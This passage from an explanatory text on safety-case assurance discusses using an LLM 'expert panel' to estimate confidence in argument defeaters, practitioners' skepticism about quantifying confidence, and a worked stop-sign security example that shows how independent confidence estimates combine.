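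Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points. The method is therefore reproducible, but it could still be inaccurate because all 50 "experts" are the same model and share its mistakes. Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and report that it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Good calibration is a weak test, since someone who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen. The test also used questions that eventually get an answer, while nobody may ever find out whether an argument's defeater was true.

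Most safety practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantifying confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying it, because the process can improve the safety case even when the numbers aren't credible. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think the relationships between the numbers can matter more than their values.

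For the stop-sign security claim, an assessor might be 90% confident that the measured 82% is correct for the stated attacks and 60% confident that no affordable attack does much better. If the claim requires both and they are independent, the combined confidence is 54%. Photographing more signs might raise the 90% to 99% and the total to 59%. Trying a different kind of attack and finding that it does no better might raise the 60% to 75% and the total to 67.5%. These inputs are guesses, but trying the new attack is still the better use of the money unless the assessor has badly misjudged how much each test would add.
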